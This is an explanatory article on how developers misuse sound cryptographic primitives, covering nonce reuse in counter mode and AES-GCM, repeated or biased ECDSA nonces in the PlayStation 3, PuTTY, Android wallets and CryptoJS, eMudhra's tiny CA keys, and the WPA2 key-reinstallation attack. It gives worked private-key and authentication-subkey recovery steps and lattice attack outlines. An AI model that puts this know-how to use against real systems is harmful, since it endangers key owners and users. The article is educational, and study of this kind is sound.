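# Misuse of Cryptographic Primitives by Developers Who Violate Their Usage Conditions

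## What a cryptographic guarantee promises and what it assumes

Cryptography protects information mathematically, so that an outsider who intercepts data can neither read it nor alter it unnoticed. Software does this with primitives, which are basic building blocks such as ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes. A small number of specialists design them, and most programmers take them ready-made from a library. Every primitive comes with usage conditions, which are rules about what its user must or must not do, and its security guarantee holds only if the user follows them. Misuse means using a sound primitive in a way that violates one of these conditions. A developer (here, anyone who writes software that calls a cryptographic library) can misuse a primitive and see no sign of it, because the program still runs and messages still arrive and decrypt correctly, so an attacker may be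 the first to notice the problem.

### The basic terms

The *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several services that cryptography can provide, including confidentiality, data integrity, and the authentication of identities and sources. Different primitives provide different services, and much misuse begins when a developer expects a service that the chosen primitive doesn't provide.

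A key is a secret string of bits, typically 128 or 256 bits long. A cipher uses the key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that only a holder of the right key can turn back. The algorithm is public. A block cipher works on blocks of a fixed size, and a mode of operation extends it to messages of any length. AES, the most common block cipher, uses 128-bit blocks. Some ciphers and modes produce a keystream, a sequence of bytes that depends on the key, and XOR it with the message. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, so XORing with the same value twice restores the original.

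A hash function uses no key and condenses an input of any length to a short digest of fixed length. A good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest, or to recover an unknown, hard-to-guess input from its digest. An authentication tag is a short value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two values differ. A digital signature does a similar job with two keys. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

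Many encryption schemes also take a nonce, a number that must not repeat under the same key. Initialization vector (IV) is an older, looser term for the starting value of an encryption mode. Modern protocols mostly use authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD). Bozhko writes in *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms* that AEAD provides both confidentiality and integrity. An AEAD encryption call takes a key, a nonce, the plaintext and the associated data, which is data such as an address header that is sent unencrypted but that nobody should be able to change.

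### A theorem with conditions

What does it mean to prove that such a scheme is secure? In 2004 the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway gave a definition that suits the purpose here, because it puts the user's part in plain view. Rogaway, in *Nonce-Based Symmetric Encryption*, describes a game. An attacker submits messages of their own choosing, each with a nonce, to a box they cannot open. The box either encrypts each message under a randomly drawn key or ignores it and returns random bits of the same length. At the end the attacker outputs 1 to guess "real encryption" and 0 to guess "random bits". The attacker's advantage is a difference of two probabilities:

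advantage = Pr[output 1, given real encryption] − Pr[output 1, given random bits]

An advantage of 0 means that the attacker learns nothing from the ciphertexts that it could not learn from random noise. An advantage near 1 means that it can nearly always distinguish ciphertexts from noise. This standard is demanding because it lets the attacker choose the messages, which a real eavesdropper can rarely do. A scheme that meets it also meets weaker, more intuitive standards.

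The attacker must be "nonce-respecting" throughout, meaning they may choose any nonces in any order but may never submit the same one twice for encryption.

Rogaway's theorem covers a simple form of counter mode, which builds a keystream from a block cipher. If the key is random, no nonce repeats, and the attacker's queries total at most σ blocks of n bits, the attacker's advantage is at most σ²/2ⁿ. (Theorems about other schemes often count messages, usually written q, instead of blocks or as well as blocks.) AES has 128-bit blocks, so for σ = 2⁴⁰ blocks, or about 17.6 terabytes, the bound is 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸, roughly one in 280 trillion. A block cipher under one key never maps two different inputs to the same output, while truly random blocks occasionally coincide. The bound grows with the square of σ because an attacker who collects σ blocks can look for a coincidence among about σ²/2 pairs.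 At σ = 2⁶⁴ the bound reaches 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

The theorem also makes a less visible assumption, that the block cipher is a random shuffling of all 2ⁿ possible blocks. AES is a fixed public algorithm, so applying the theorem to it requires adding a term for the attacker's ability to tell AES from a random shuffling. Nobody has proved that this term is small, but cryptographers believe it is because they have attacked AES for decades without much success. Public-key cryptography is in a similar position. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that for many schemes there is a proof that an efficient attack would yield an efficient solution to a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question.

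The theorem rests on a mathematical assumption, that the cipher is as strong as it looks, and on assumptions about how people use it. These usage conditions require the user to draw the key at random, keep the nonces distinct and stop using the key before it reaches its limit. If all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows that an attacker's advantage is small. If one fails, the theorem no longer applies, though the scheme may still be secure. Determining the effect of a violation requires looking at how the scheme works.

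### The simplest violation

Counter mode encrypts a message by first applying the block cipher to the nonce followed by a counter that starts at zero. It then adds one to the counter and applies the cipher again, repeating until it has enough output. These outputs form the keystream, and the scheme XORs them with the message to produce the ciphertext. The keystream does not depend on the message, so two messages encrypted under the same key and nonce are XORed with the same keystream.

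For example, at one byte position, the first message has 0x48 (hexadecimal for the letter H in ASCII), the second has 0x4E (the letter N), and the keystream has 0x9A.

| | First message | Second message | XOR of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 0x48 | 0x4E | 0x06 |
| Keystream | 0x9A | 0x9A | 0x00 |
| Ciphertext | 0xD2 | 0xD4 | 0x06 |

An eavesdropper sees only the ciphertext bytes 0xD2 and 0xD4. XORing them cancels the keystream byte they share, so the eavesdropper gets 0x06, the XOR of the two plaintext bytes, without knowing the key.

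In a long text, this leak is often enough to recover both messages. Suppose the eavesdropper knows that both bytes are capital letters. Under separate keystreams, all 26 × 26 = 676 combinations would remain possible, but only 22 of them have an XOR of 0x06. The eavesdropper can narrow the possibilities this way at every position, then use spelling and grammar to choose among them. If the eavesdropper already knows the first message, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, XORing its byte 0x48 with 0x06 gives the second message's byte, 0x4E.

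In Rogaway's game, an attacker allowed to repeat a nonce submits two messages under the same nonce, XORs the two answers and checks whether the result equals the XOR of the messages. It always does if the answers are real encryptions, but almost never does if they are random bits, unless the messages are very short. The attacker's advantage is therefore close to 1. A longer key would not help, because the attacker's calculation does not use the key.

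Keeping nonces distinct is a fairly mild requirement, which a simple counter satisfies. Other modes require more. In the older CBC mode, the sender XORs the first plaintext block with the IV before encrypting it. Rogaway complains that books approve of using a counter, or the last ciphertext block of the previous message, as this IV, and shows that a strong notion of privacy rules out both. An attacker can predict such an IV and use it to test a guess about an earlier message. Suppose the sender encrypted a block M under the IV N, and the attacker suspects that M was G. The attacker predicts the next IV, N′, and gets the sender to encrypt the block N′ XOR N XOR G. The sender XORs this block with N′, so the cipher receives N XOR G, and the output matches the earlier ciphertext exactly when the guess was right. The attack works even though no IV has repeated, so a developer who reads "IV" as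 "any fresh number" can miss CBC's requirement that the IV be unpredictable.

### Six kinds of usage condition

The conditions that developers violate in practice fall into six kinds.

| Condition | Example | What a violation can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do not repeat a value | The nonce in counter mode | Relations between plaintexts leak |
| Keep a secret unpredictable | A key from a good random source | An attacker tries the likely values until one fits |
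| Keep a quantity under a limit | The number of blocks encrypted under one key | The bound on the attacker's advantage rises until it is useless |
| Fix the algorithm in advance | A receiver who decides how to verify messages before any arrive | A forger selects a check that they can pass |
| Check the other party's identity | An app that confirms whose certificate it received | Strong encryption protects a conversation with an impostor |
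| Choose a primitive that suits the job | A deliberately slow hash for stored passwords | A thief tests guesses at enormous speed |

These kinds of condition overlap. A CBC initialization vector becomes public when it is sent, but until then it must be unpredictable, like a secret. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, requires a number that is both secret and fresh for every signature, and Sony exposed the PlayStation 3's signing key by reusing that number. The harm from violating a condition also varies considerably within a kind. Repeating a nonce in AES-GCM, the most widely deployed AEAD scheme, endangers the authentication tags as well as the plaintexts.

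The first three conditions in the table are explicit hypotheses of Rogaway's theorem. The other three are built into the game itself, so a developer would not find them by studying the hypotheses. In the game, a single encryption function is fixed before play begins, the intended parties hold the key, and the attacker tries to learn about messages.

The privacy theorem for counter mode gives no protection against an attacker with a different aim, even when the user has met all of its hypotheses. An attacker who intercepts the byte 0xD2 from the example can XOR it with 0x06 and pass on 0xD4, which the receiver decrypts to 0x4E. This changes H to N, and the attacker needs neither the key nor a repeated nonce. Rogaway handles this with a separate definition, authenticity, under which an attacker wins by producing any new ciphertext that the receiver accepts as valid. Plain counter mode doesn't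 meet this definition because it accepts every ciphertext. It is a sound primitive for confidentiality, but a developer who needs to detect tampering should not rely on it.

### Misuse, broken primitives and library errors

Encrypted data can leak because the primitive itself is weak, as well as because developers misused it. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) notes that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if no one can use the weakness against a working system. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. It advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.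 The NSA and two other agencies nevertheless saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

A developer who relies on one of those systems may have met every usage condition, but the mathematical assumption behind the system has weakened, and calling the library carefully will not restore it.

A security proof can fail without the primitive itself failing. Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu (2012), in *Breaking and Repairing GCM Security Proofs*, found an invalid lemma beneath the original proofs for GCM, the mode in AES-GCM, and then repaired the proofs. Because of the invalid lemma, the designers had not justified their stated security bounds. The scheme itself had not changed, but for some years its users had a weaker guarantee than they thought.

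A library error is a fault in the code that implements the primitive or the protocol around it. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a missing length check in the widely used OpenSSL library that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. The mathematics was sound, but even developers who had called OpenSSL exactly as documented were exposed. A single corrected release could fix the flaw for everyone who installed it, though they still had to replace any leaked keys. Misuse has no such central fix, because the fault is in each program that calls the library incorrectly.

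The line between a library error and misuse depends on where the library's responsibility ends. Conventional definitions of encryption had the algorithm generate its own randomness or keep its own counter, while the user supplied a key and a message. Rogaway's definition makes the nonce an input, so that "the user and not the encryption algorithm" is responsible for it. If a library takes the nonce as an argument and an app developer passes the same one twice, the app developer has misused the cipher. If the library is responsible for choosing nonces and repeats one, the same condition is violated and the leak is the same, but the library author has misused the cipher, and for the app developer it is a library error.

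## Signing secrets that repeat or can be predicted

Repeating the secret number in ECDSA reveals the private key, whereas repeating a nonce in counter mode exposes messages but not the key. With the private key, an attacker can sign anything in the owner's name. Given enough signatures, an attacker can often recover the key from just a few bits of each secret number.

### The signing equation

ECDSA works with points on an elliptic curve, which have their own rule for addition. Everyone starts from the same public point, G. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point dG, which is the sum of d copies of G. Nobody knows a practical way to get from dG back to d if d is a huge random number. The multiples of G start to repeat after n steps, so the signer does all other arithmetic modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n.

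To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a number z, picks a fresh secret number k between 1 and n − 1, and computes

s = (z + r·d)/k mod n

Here r is the x-coordinate of the point kG, reduced modulo n. Dividing by k means multiplying by the number whose product with k leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The signature is the pair (r, s).

Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows z, r, s and n, but not k or d. That is one equation with two unknowns. Further signatures don't help, because each one adds an equation and also a new k. But if the signer uses the same k twice, r is the same both times, and the attacker has two equations for the same two unknowns:

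s1·k = z1 + r·d

s2·k = z2 + r·d

Subtracting the second from the first removes d and gives k, and putting k back into the first gives d:

k = (z1 − z2)/(s1 − s2) mod n

d = (s1·k − z1)/r mod n

For a small example, let n = 101 and r = 45. (The value of r is given here, but a real scheme computes it from k on the curve.) One signature has z1 = 20 and s1 = 31, and the other has z2 = 50 and s2 = 84. Modulo 101, z1 − z2 = −30 ≡ 71 and s1 − s2 = −53 ≡ 48. Dividing by 48 is the same as multiplying by 40, since 48 × 40 = 1920 = 19 × 101 + 1, so k = 71 × 40 = 2840 ≡ 12. Next, s1·k − z1 = 31 × 12 − 20 = 352 ≡ 49. Dividing by 45 is the same as multiplying by 9, so the private key is d = 49 × 9 = 441 ≡ 37.

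The calculation has the same few steps with a real n of 256 bits or more and takes a computer well under a second, so a longer key does not protect against it. The reuse is also easy to spot because the two signatures have the same r.

### The PlayStation 3

Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, which was supposed to run only software that Sony had signed. The hacker group fail0verflow explained how in a talk in December 2010. The slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), give the same derivation using different symbols and contrast Sony's practice with the group's own signing code, which reads 30 fresh random bytes for every signature.

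The console started up through a chain of small programs called loaders, each of which decrypted the next piece of software and checked its signature. The signatures were in an encrypted part of each file, so the group needed Sony's decryption keys to study them. It got those keys through an ordinary programming error. A loader copied a list of revoked programs into protected memory without checking the length written in the list, so an overlong list could overwrite the loader's own code. Once the group had decrypted the signatures, it needed only algebra to recover the signing key.

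Cryptographers discussed the case in a Usenet thread, *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures* (Grieu, 2010), which began on the day of the talk. According to a comment quoted there, each type of loader had its own signing key and its own value of k, which stayed the same across versions of the loader. One participant concluded that Sony had written its own version of ECDSA from scratch. Another thought that Sony had failed to seed its random-number generator with an unpredictable starting value. The use of a different k for each key fits the first explanation better, since an unseeded generator would tend to produce the same k for different keys too. Either way, this was misuse, because ECDSA worked as designed and Sony's signing software violated its usage condition.

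The private keys let anyone sign software that the console would accept as Sony's, whether that was Linux, a home-made program or a pirated game. Sony could only partly repair this with an update. According to the slides, an update could replace most of the loaders, but not bootldr, which began the start-up, or metldr, which ran the other loaders. Sony could not revoke either of them. In January 2011 the hacker George Hotz published the private key whose signatures metldr accepted. From then on anyone could sign a replacement loader for consoles already sold. The talk's abstract, by bushing and colleagues, puts sales by then at over 35 million. Sony could use new keys in later software and hardware, but it could not make the old metldr reject the old key.

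### When a few bits are enough

Someone in the thread remarked that Sony had reused a nonce. Grieu answered that ECDSA requires more than a nonce, because k must be a secret random number, and any known relation between the values of k in different signatures can be disastrous. An attacker who knows k for a single signature can compute the private key as d = (s·k − z)/r, but one who knows only part of each k needs more signatures and a harder calculation.

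Rearranging the signing equation gives, for signature number i,

kᵢ = tᵢ·d + aᵢ mod n, where tᵢ = rᵢ/sᵢ and aᵢ = zᵢ/sᵢ

The attacker can compute every t and every a. In the small example, the first signature gives k = 21d + 43 mod 101. Suppose the attacker knows only that k lies between 1 and 16. Then just 16 values of d are possible. Another signature with a different k in the same range rules out about 84 percent of the remaining wrong values, and after three or four signatures only the true key usually remains.

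The same counting argument applies at full size. If n has L bits and the top b bits of every k are zero, a wrong d has about a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of passing the test for one signature. The attacker therefore needs roughly L/b signatures before the true key is likely to be the only candidate left.

Nobody can test 2²⁵⁶ candidates one at a time, however. Finding d from partial knowledge of many such equations is known as the hidden number problem, which Dan Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan posed in 1996, and the usual way to solve it is with a lattice. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made by adding and subtracting whole copies of a few starting vectors. Suppose the attacker has m signatures and knows that every k is smaller than some bound B. The starting vectors are:

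- (t₁, …, tₘ, B/n, 0)
- (a₁, …, aₘ, 0, B)
- m more vectors, each with n in one of the first m positions and 0 everywhere else

Adding d copies of the first vector to one copy of the second, then subtracting n as many times as needed from any entry that has grown too large, gives the point (k₁, …, kₘ, dB/n, B). None of its entries exceeds B, so it is unusually close to the origin. Standard algorithms such as LLL are good at finding such short vectors when the number of dimensions is modest. The attacker can then read d from the vector. A weaker bias requires more signatures and so more dimensions, which makes the search harder. For a bias of about one bit, attackers often use a statistical method by Daniel Bleichenbacher that needs far more signatures.

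In *Biased Nonce Sense* (2019), Joachim Breitner and Nadia Heninger applied the lattice method to signatures from public blockchains and internet scans. They computed hundreds of Bitcoin private keys and dozens of keys for Ethereum, Ripple, SSH and HTTPS. Some signers had used values of k that were far too short, such as 64 or 128 bits instead of 256, and others had used values that shared many of their bits. By the count above, two signatures carry just enough information to find the key if k has 128 bits, and a third gives some margin. Breitner and Heninger inferred the faults from the signatures and attributed them to several implementations, but the signatures alone can't show whether an app developer or a library author was responsible in each case.

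The cause is much clearer for PuTTY, a Windows program for logging in to remote computers. In April 2024 Fabian Bäumer and Marcus Brinkmann of Ruhr University Bochum disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-31497, in how it signed with keys on the curve P-521. PuTTY's developers had not wanted to rely on Windows for good random numbers, so the program computed k by hashing the private key and the message. Deterministic signing of this kind is sound if it is designed properly, but PuTTY's hash had 512 bits and n has 521, so the top nine bits of every k were zero. About 60 signatures were enough to recover a key, close to the estimate of 521/9, or 58.

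An eavesdropper could not collect the signatures from the network, because PuTTY sends them inside an encrypted connection. But a dishonest server could gather them as the user logged in, and some programmers had published signatures by signing code with the same key. PuTTY's developers made the mistake in cryptographic code they wrote themselves. The developers of FileZilla, WinSCP and other programs inherited it by including PuTTY's code. All users of affected keys had to replace them, because the update corrected only new signatures.

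### Generators that were not random enough

Every signer needs random numbers for d, and most need them for k as well. Developers usually get them from a function in the operating system or a library, which they have to trust because predictable output can look as irregular as random output.

In August 2013 Bitcoin developers warned that any wallet app that generated its keys on an Android phone was at risk. Android's SecureRandom function, which was supposed to give Java programs secret random numbers, did not always initialise its generator properly. As a result, some wallets signed two transactions with the same k. Bitcoin transactions are public, so thieves could search them for a repeated r and apply the two formulas above. They took about 55 bitcoins. The error was in the library, as the wallets' developers had called the right function. They still had to release new versions, and users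 had to move their money to new keys.

Responsibility is more divided in the case of CryptoJS, a JavaScript library. Antipov (2026), in *От 2^128 до жалких 2^39* ("From 2^128 to a pitiful 2^39"), describes an investigation by the security company Coinspect into thefts from cryptocurrency wallets. Several wallet apps had used the library's random function to create recovery phrases, the lists of words from which a wallet derives all its keys. A phrase with a nominal 128 bits of randomness should have 2¹²⁸ possible values, but the function could produce only about 2³⁹, or about 2⁴⁷ for 256-bit phrases. At a million guesses a second, an attacker would need a little over six days to try 2³⁹ values and about 10²⁵ years to try 2¹²⁸.

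Those figures match how the function worked. It took a starting value of about 32 bits from Math.random, JavaScript's general-purpose random number generator, which is not meant for secrets. It calculated the rest of the output from that value, apart from a random choice of plus or minus at each step. Each choice adds one bit to the initial 32, which gives 39 bits for a 128-bit output with seven choices and 47 bits for a 256-bit output with fifteen.

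Coinspect found 2,114 compromised phrases and estimated that thefts between late May and mid-July 2026 took at least $5.69 million, including $2.18 million from one account.

The flaw dates from 2014, and the library's history makes it harder to excuse. Versions 3.2.0 and 3.2.1 switched to a secure generator, but version 3.3.0 went back to the old code because the maintainers thought the change too disruptive for existing programs. They restored the secure generator for good in version 4.0.0, in February 2020, but published a security advisory only in August 2026. Before 2020, a developer who asked a cryptography library for random numbers made a reasonable choice, and the fault was the library's. After that, the developer could have avoided the flaw by updating. One of the five affected apps, Bitcoin Libre, did not fix the problem until 2024, and two others had closed down and will never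 fix it. Updating an app does not strengthen old phrases, so their owners have to create a new phrase and transfer everything.

A flaw in the random-number generator of Coldcard, a Bitcoin hardware wallet, may have let thieves take $88.6 million, according to *Coldcard RNG Flaw Linked to Suspected $88.6M Bitcoin Theft* (Jungco, 2026).

### The eMudhra certificate keys

In October 2026 a researcher calling himself Wayne reported that anyone could find eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority (CA), in at most 255 steps. A CA is a company that browsers and other programs trust to sign certificates confirming which public key belongs to which website. Six of the keys were for website certificates and two were for signing software. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026) records that Wayne proved his claim by signing a short message with each key.

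A private key on P-384, the curve eMudhra used, should be a random 384-bit number. The eight keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all of them from the public certificates in less than a second by computing multiples of the curve's base point (G, 2G, 3G and so on) until one matched each public key. The certificates were otherwise correct. The point 4G is a valid point on the curve, so software that checks only whether a public key is well formed will accept it.

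The keys had been available to anyone since April 2025. An attacker with one of them could issue a certificate for any website, but could impersonate the site only from a position on the network between it and its visitor. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on 17 October, the day of Wayne's report, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. Chrome's users probably had some protection before that, because Chrome accepts only certificates that appear in public logs, and the logs contained no website certificates from these CAs. Helme worries more about software other than browsers, such as curl, Python and Java. By default, these tools check neither the logs nor whether a CA has withdrawn a certificate, so they remained exposed until someone updated their lists of trusted CAs. eMudhra announced that it would leave the global website-certificate business, Greig (2026) reported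 on 22 October in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*.

Engineers quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Compromised TLS Certificates*, first guessed that eMudhra had ended up with the number 4 as a key because someone had set a size parameter to 1, or because example code had slipped into production. In its preliminary account, which Hochstein (2026) quotes at length in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, eMudhra says that on the day it created the keys, it generated a sound set inside a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys. It planned to export them to data centres in the United States and Europe for customers who wanted their data kept there, so staff rehearsed the export by encrypting each key, decrypting it and importing it again. The module then held two objects for each CA, with the same label but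 different data. Nobody noticed, and eMudhra issued the certificates for the weak keys.

That account doesn't explain why each re-imported key was one byte long. The eight values are spread between 0 and 255 much as random bytes would be, which is consistent with a script that cut each key down to one byte, but eight values are weak evidence. eMudhra has hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. From what the company has said so far, the fault lay in its own script and in its choice between two objects with the same label, so this was misuse by the key's owner, not a library error.

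A simple test of the public keys would have caught eMudhra's private key of 4. Hanno Böck, who develops badkeys, a program that looks for insecure public keys, describes the near miss in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (2026). In November 2025, almost a year before Wayne's report, the contributor Theo Buehler suggested that badkeys check for small private keys on elliptic curves. Böck already had a script that generated the keys from 1 to 16, and he already scanned every certificate in a public database of CAs. Adding those keys to the program's blocklist would have exposed the key 4 at the next scan. Böck wanted a more elegant method that would cover a larger range, but he found it too complicated to write quickly and turned to other work.

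That other work led to the discovery of a similar mistake in the use of RSA, an older public-key system. An RSA key pair has a public exponent, which is nearly always 65537, and a private exponent, which should be a huge secret number. Böck found that the file-transfer program CompleteFTP swapped the two on Linux, so every key it made there had 65537 as its private exponent.

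## Repeated nonces in AES-GCM

Unlike the secret number in ECDSA, an AES-GCM nonce can be public and predictable, as long as it differs for every message under the same key. If a sender repeats one, an eavesdropper learns the XOR of the two plaintexts, as in plain counter mode. The eavesdropper can usually also recover the authentication subkey, which protects every message under that key from tampering. This loss is worse because it also affects messages whose nonces never repeated.

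### How AES-GCM works

The sender starts with a key, a message and a nonce, which is normally 96 bits long.

1. The sender encrypts a block of 128 zero bits with AES. The result, H, is secret and stays the same for as long as the key does.
2. The sender encrypts the message in counter mode, using the nonce followed by a 32-bit counter that starts at 2. This gives the ciphertext blocks B₁ to Bₙ.
3. The sender also encrypts the block in which the counter is 1. The result, S, is not part of the keystream.
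4. The sender computes the tag T from the ciphertext, H and S.

The last step needs a way to add and multiply 128-bit blocks. Adding is XOR. To multiply, the sender treats the bits of each block as the coefficients of a polynomial, multiplies the polynomials and reduces the result by a fixed rule until it fits into 128 bits again. Division by anything except zero also works. Without associated data, the tag is

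T = B₁·Hⁿ⁺¹ ⊕ B₂·Hⁿ ⊕ … ⊕ Bₙ·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ S

where L is a block that records the lengths. Blocks of associated data would come before B₁, with higher powers of H. In other words, the ciphertext supplies the coefficients of a polynomial, the sender evaluates it at the secret point H, and S masks the answer.

As long as no nonce repeats, S looks like a new random block each time, so the tags reveal nothing useful about H. A forger who changes the ciphertext has to guess how the polynomial's value at H changes. Two different polynomials of degree n + 1 agree at no more than n + 1 points, so a forgery of the same length succeeds with probability at most (n + 1)/2¹²⁸.

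### Joux's attack

In 2006, while NIST was standardising GCM, the cryptographer Antoine Joux told the agency about an attack that works when a nonce repeats. He named it the "forbidden attack" because cryptanalysts normally assume that nonces are unique.

Suppose a sender encrypts two one-block messages of equal length under the same key and nonce, without associated data. The ciphertexts are C1 and C2, and the tags are

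T1 = C1·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ S

T2 = C2·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ S

S is the same in both because it depends only on the key and the nonce, and L is the same because the lengths are equal. XORing the two equations removes both terms:

T1 ⊕ T2 = (C1 ⊕ C2)·H²

H² = (T1 ⊕ T2)/(C1 ⊕ C2)

The attacker has seen everything on the right-hand side. Every block has exactly one square root in this arithmetic, so the attacker can recover H by squaring the right-hand side 127 times.

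The same calculation works with 4-bit blocks, where the reduction rule replaces x⁴ with x + 1. If C1 = 9, T1 = 6, C2 = 5 and T2 = 8, then C1 ⊕ C2 = 12 and T1 ⊕ T2 = 14. So H² = 14/12, which is 6 because 12·6 = (x³ + x²)(x² + x) = x⁵ + x³, which reduces to x³ + x² + x, or 14. Since 7·7 = 6 in this arithmetic, H = 7. To replace the first ciphertext with 3, the attacker computes the new tag as T1 ⊕ (C1 ⊕ 3)·H² = 6 ⊕ 10·6 = 6 ⊕ 9 = 15, and the receiver will accept it.

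For longer messages, XORing the two tag equations still gives a polynomial whose coefficients the attacker knows and which has H as a root, but it may have other roots too. The attacker factors it to get a list of candidates for H. A TLS record (TLS is the protocol behind HTTPS) can hold about 16 kilobytes, or 1,024 blocks, so the polynomial can have a degree of about a thousand and in principle as many roots. The list is usually short, though, because a random polynomial over this field has about one root on average. Another repeated nonce gives a second polynomial, and the attacker can rule out any candidate that isn't a root of both.

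An attacker who knows H can take any message sent under the same key, remove the polynomial's value from its tag to get S, and compute a valid tag for a different ciphertext with that nonce. To choose what the receiver will read, the attacker also needs the keystream, which they can get by XORing the ciphertext with the plaintext wherever the plaintext is known, as with a public web page. H does not reveal the AES key, so messages stay confidential if their nonces never repeated and the attacker cannot guess their contents.

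### A choice that TLS 1.2 left open

Cloudflare's *TLS nonce-nse* explains that in TLS 1.2, the first four bytes of the nonce are fixed for each connection and derived together with the key. The sender chooses the other eight bytes for each record and sends them with it. RFC 5288, the 2008 specification for AES-GCM in TLS, required this eight-byte value to be different for each record. It allowed implementers to use the record's sequence number but did not require it. Hanno Böck's slides, *GCM nonce reuse bugs as an example of easy to misuse crypto*, call this a bad specification because it gives no advice on how to meet the requirement.

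The specification's security section was also misleading. It said that the way TLS built the nonce was "designed to prevent counter reuse", which might well persuade an implementer that no further precautions were needed. Zauner (2016), in *RFC Errata*, reported the sentence as an error, and the corrected text says that the construction does not prevent reuse.

By then Böck and Aaron Zauner had evidence that implementers were getting it wrong. For *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries* (2016), Böck, Zauner and colleagues searched for every IPv4 address that accepted connections on the standard HTTPS port and found 48.4 million. In January 2016 they connected to these addresses with a modified version of OpenSSL and recorded the nonces each server sent, 10 in the first pass and up to 100 in the second.

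The researchers found 184 servers that repeated a nonce, about one in 263,000 of the addresses they scanned. The true number may be higher, because the scan would have missed any server that first repeated a nonce after the hundredth record. The affected sites included pages belonging to Visa, the Polish banking association and the German stock exchange.

Of the 177 servers whose behavior Böck and colleagues describe, 23 always sent a nonce of zero, and 84 sent one random nonce and then only zeros. The other 70 sent the same odd-looking nonce twice and then counted up from a random start, which is safe except for the first two records. Most of the owners never answered, but one reply led to Radware, which makes load balancers, devices that distribute a website's traffic among its servers. Radware's product used code or hardware from the chip company Cavium, and Radware fixed the fault.

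The odd values looked like leftover memory contents. Böck and colleagues found a possible cause in older versions of OpenSSL, where one function requested eight random bytes and its caller did not check whether the request had failed. When they made the random-number generator fail, OpenSSL sent leftover memory as its nonce. But unlike the real devices, the altered program could not complete a connection, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Whatever the cause, whoever wrote the TLS code was responsible for the misuse, not the website owners.

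More than 70,000 other servers appeared to pick the eight bytes at random. Adam Langley of Google had earlier checked the 200,000 most popular websites and found none that did this, so the practice seems to have been more common among less popular sites. About 19,000 of the servers were devices from the Chinese company Sangfor, which did not reply, and about 7,700 ran IBM's Lotus Domino, which IBM corrected. The danger to these servers was much smaller because a random eight-byte value is likely to repeat only after billions of records on one connection, and web servers usually close a connection long before that. Böck and colleagues based the count on whether nonces looked random, so they had to remove devices made by Check Point, whose nonces came from a generator that runs through all 2⁶⁴ − 1 nonzero values before repeating any.

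They built an attack on a browser to show that a repeated nonce mattered in practice. The attacker controls the victim's local network and gets the browser to load a page containing the attacker's script. The script makes the browser request data from the faulty server repeatedly while the attacker records the encrypted replies. When a nonce repeats, the attacker factors the polynomial to look for H. The script then sends the browser to a page on the server whose contents never change. The attacker intercepts the reply, XORs out the known contents, XORs in malicious ones and attaches a new tag. The browser accepts the page as genuine. If several candidates for H remain, the attacker can try one, since a wrong guess only makes the browser and the server start a new connection.

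TLS 1.3, which the IETF completed in 2018, no longer lets developers choose the nonce. Both ends compute it from the record's sequence number and a secret value that they derive together with the key, and the sender no longer transmits any part of it. If a server computes the nonce differently, the browser's tag check fails at the first record, so the developer finds out at once. Under TLS 1.2, by contrast, a server that always sent zero worked with every browser.

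Many systems still use TLS 1.2, and people still disagree about how much the old rule matters. In a June 2026 mailing-list thread, *The TLS-LTS draft expires in August 2026*, one participant quoted an official warning that TLS 1.2 implementations could still choose insecure nonces. Another replied that repeats would be very hard to produce, because each session starts with a new key and the nonce is part random and part counter. That is true of a careful implementation, but the 184 servers repeated their nonces within the first hundred records of a single connection, so using a new key for each session would not have prevented the repeats.

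NIST decided in 2024 to revise its GCM standard. Preuß Mattsson writes in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* that the proposed changes include clearer guidance on constructing nonces.

### A Wi-Fi counter that an attacker could reset

A nonce counter avoids repeats only if nobody resets it while the key is still in use. In WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all Wi-Fi networks in 2017, an outsider could cause such a reset. Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* summarises the attack, which he published that year with Frank Piessens.

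A device joining a WPA2 network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a session key. After receiving the third message, the device sends the fourth, installs the key and initializes the packet counter that supplies the nonces. If the fourth message is lost, the access point sends the third again. The standard specified that the device should accept this copy and reinstall the key, which also reset the counter to its starting value.

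An attacker within radio range can therefore block the fourth message and wait for the third to be repeated. By then the device has begun to send data, and when the repeated message arrives, the device goes back to the first nonce under the same key. The attacker must be between the two parties, which requires copying the real access point, including its hardware address, onto another radio channel. A fake access point with a different address would not work, because the session key depends on the hardware addresses of both sides.

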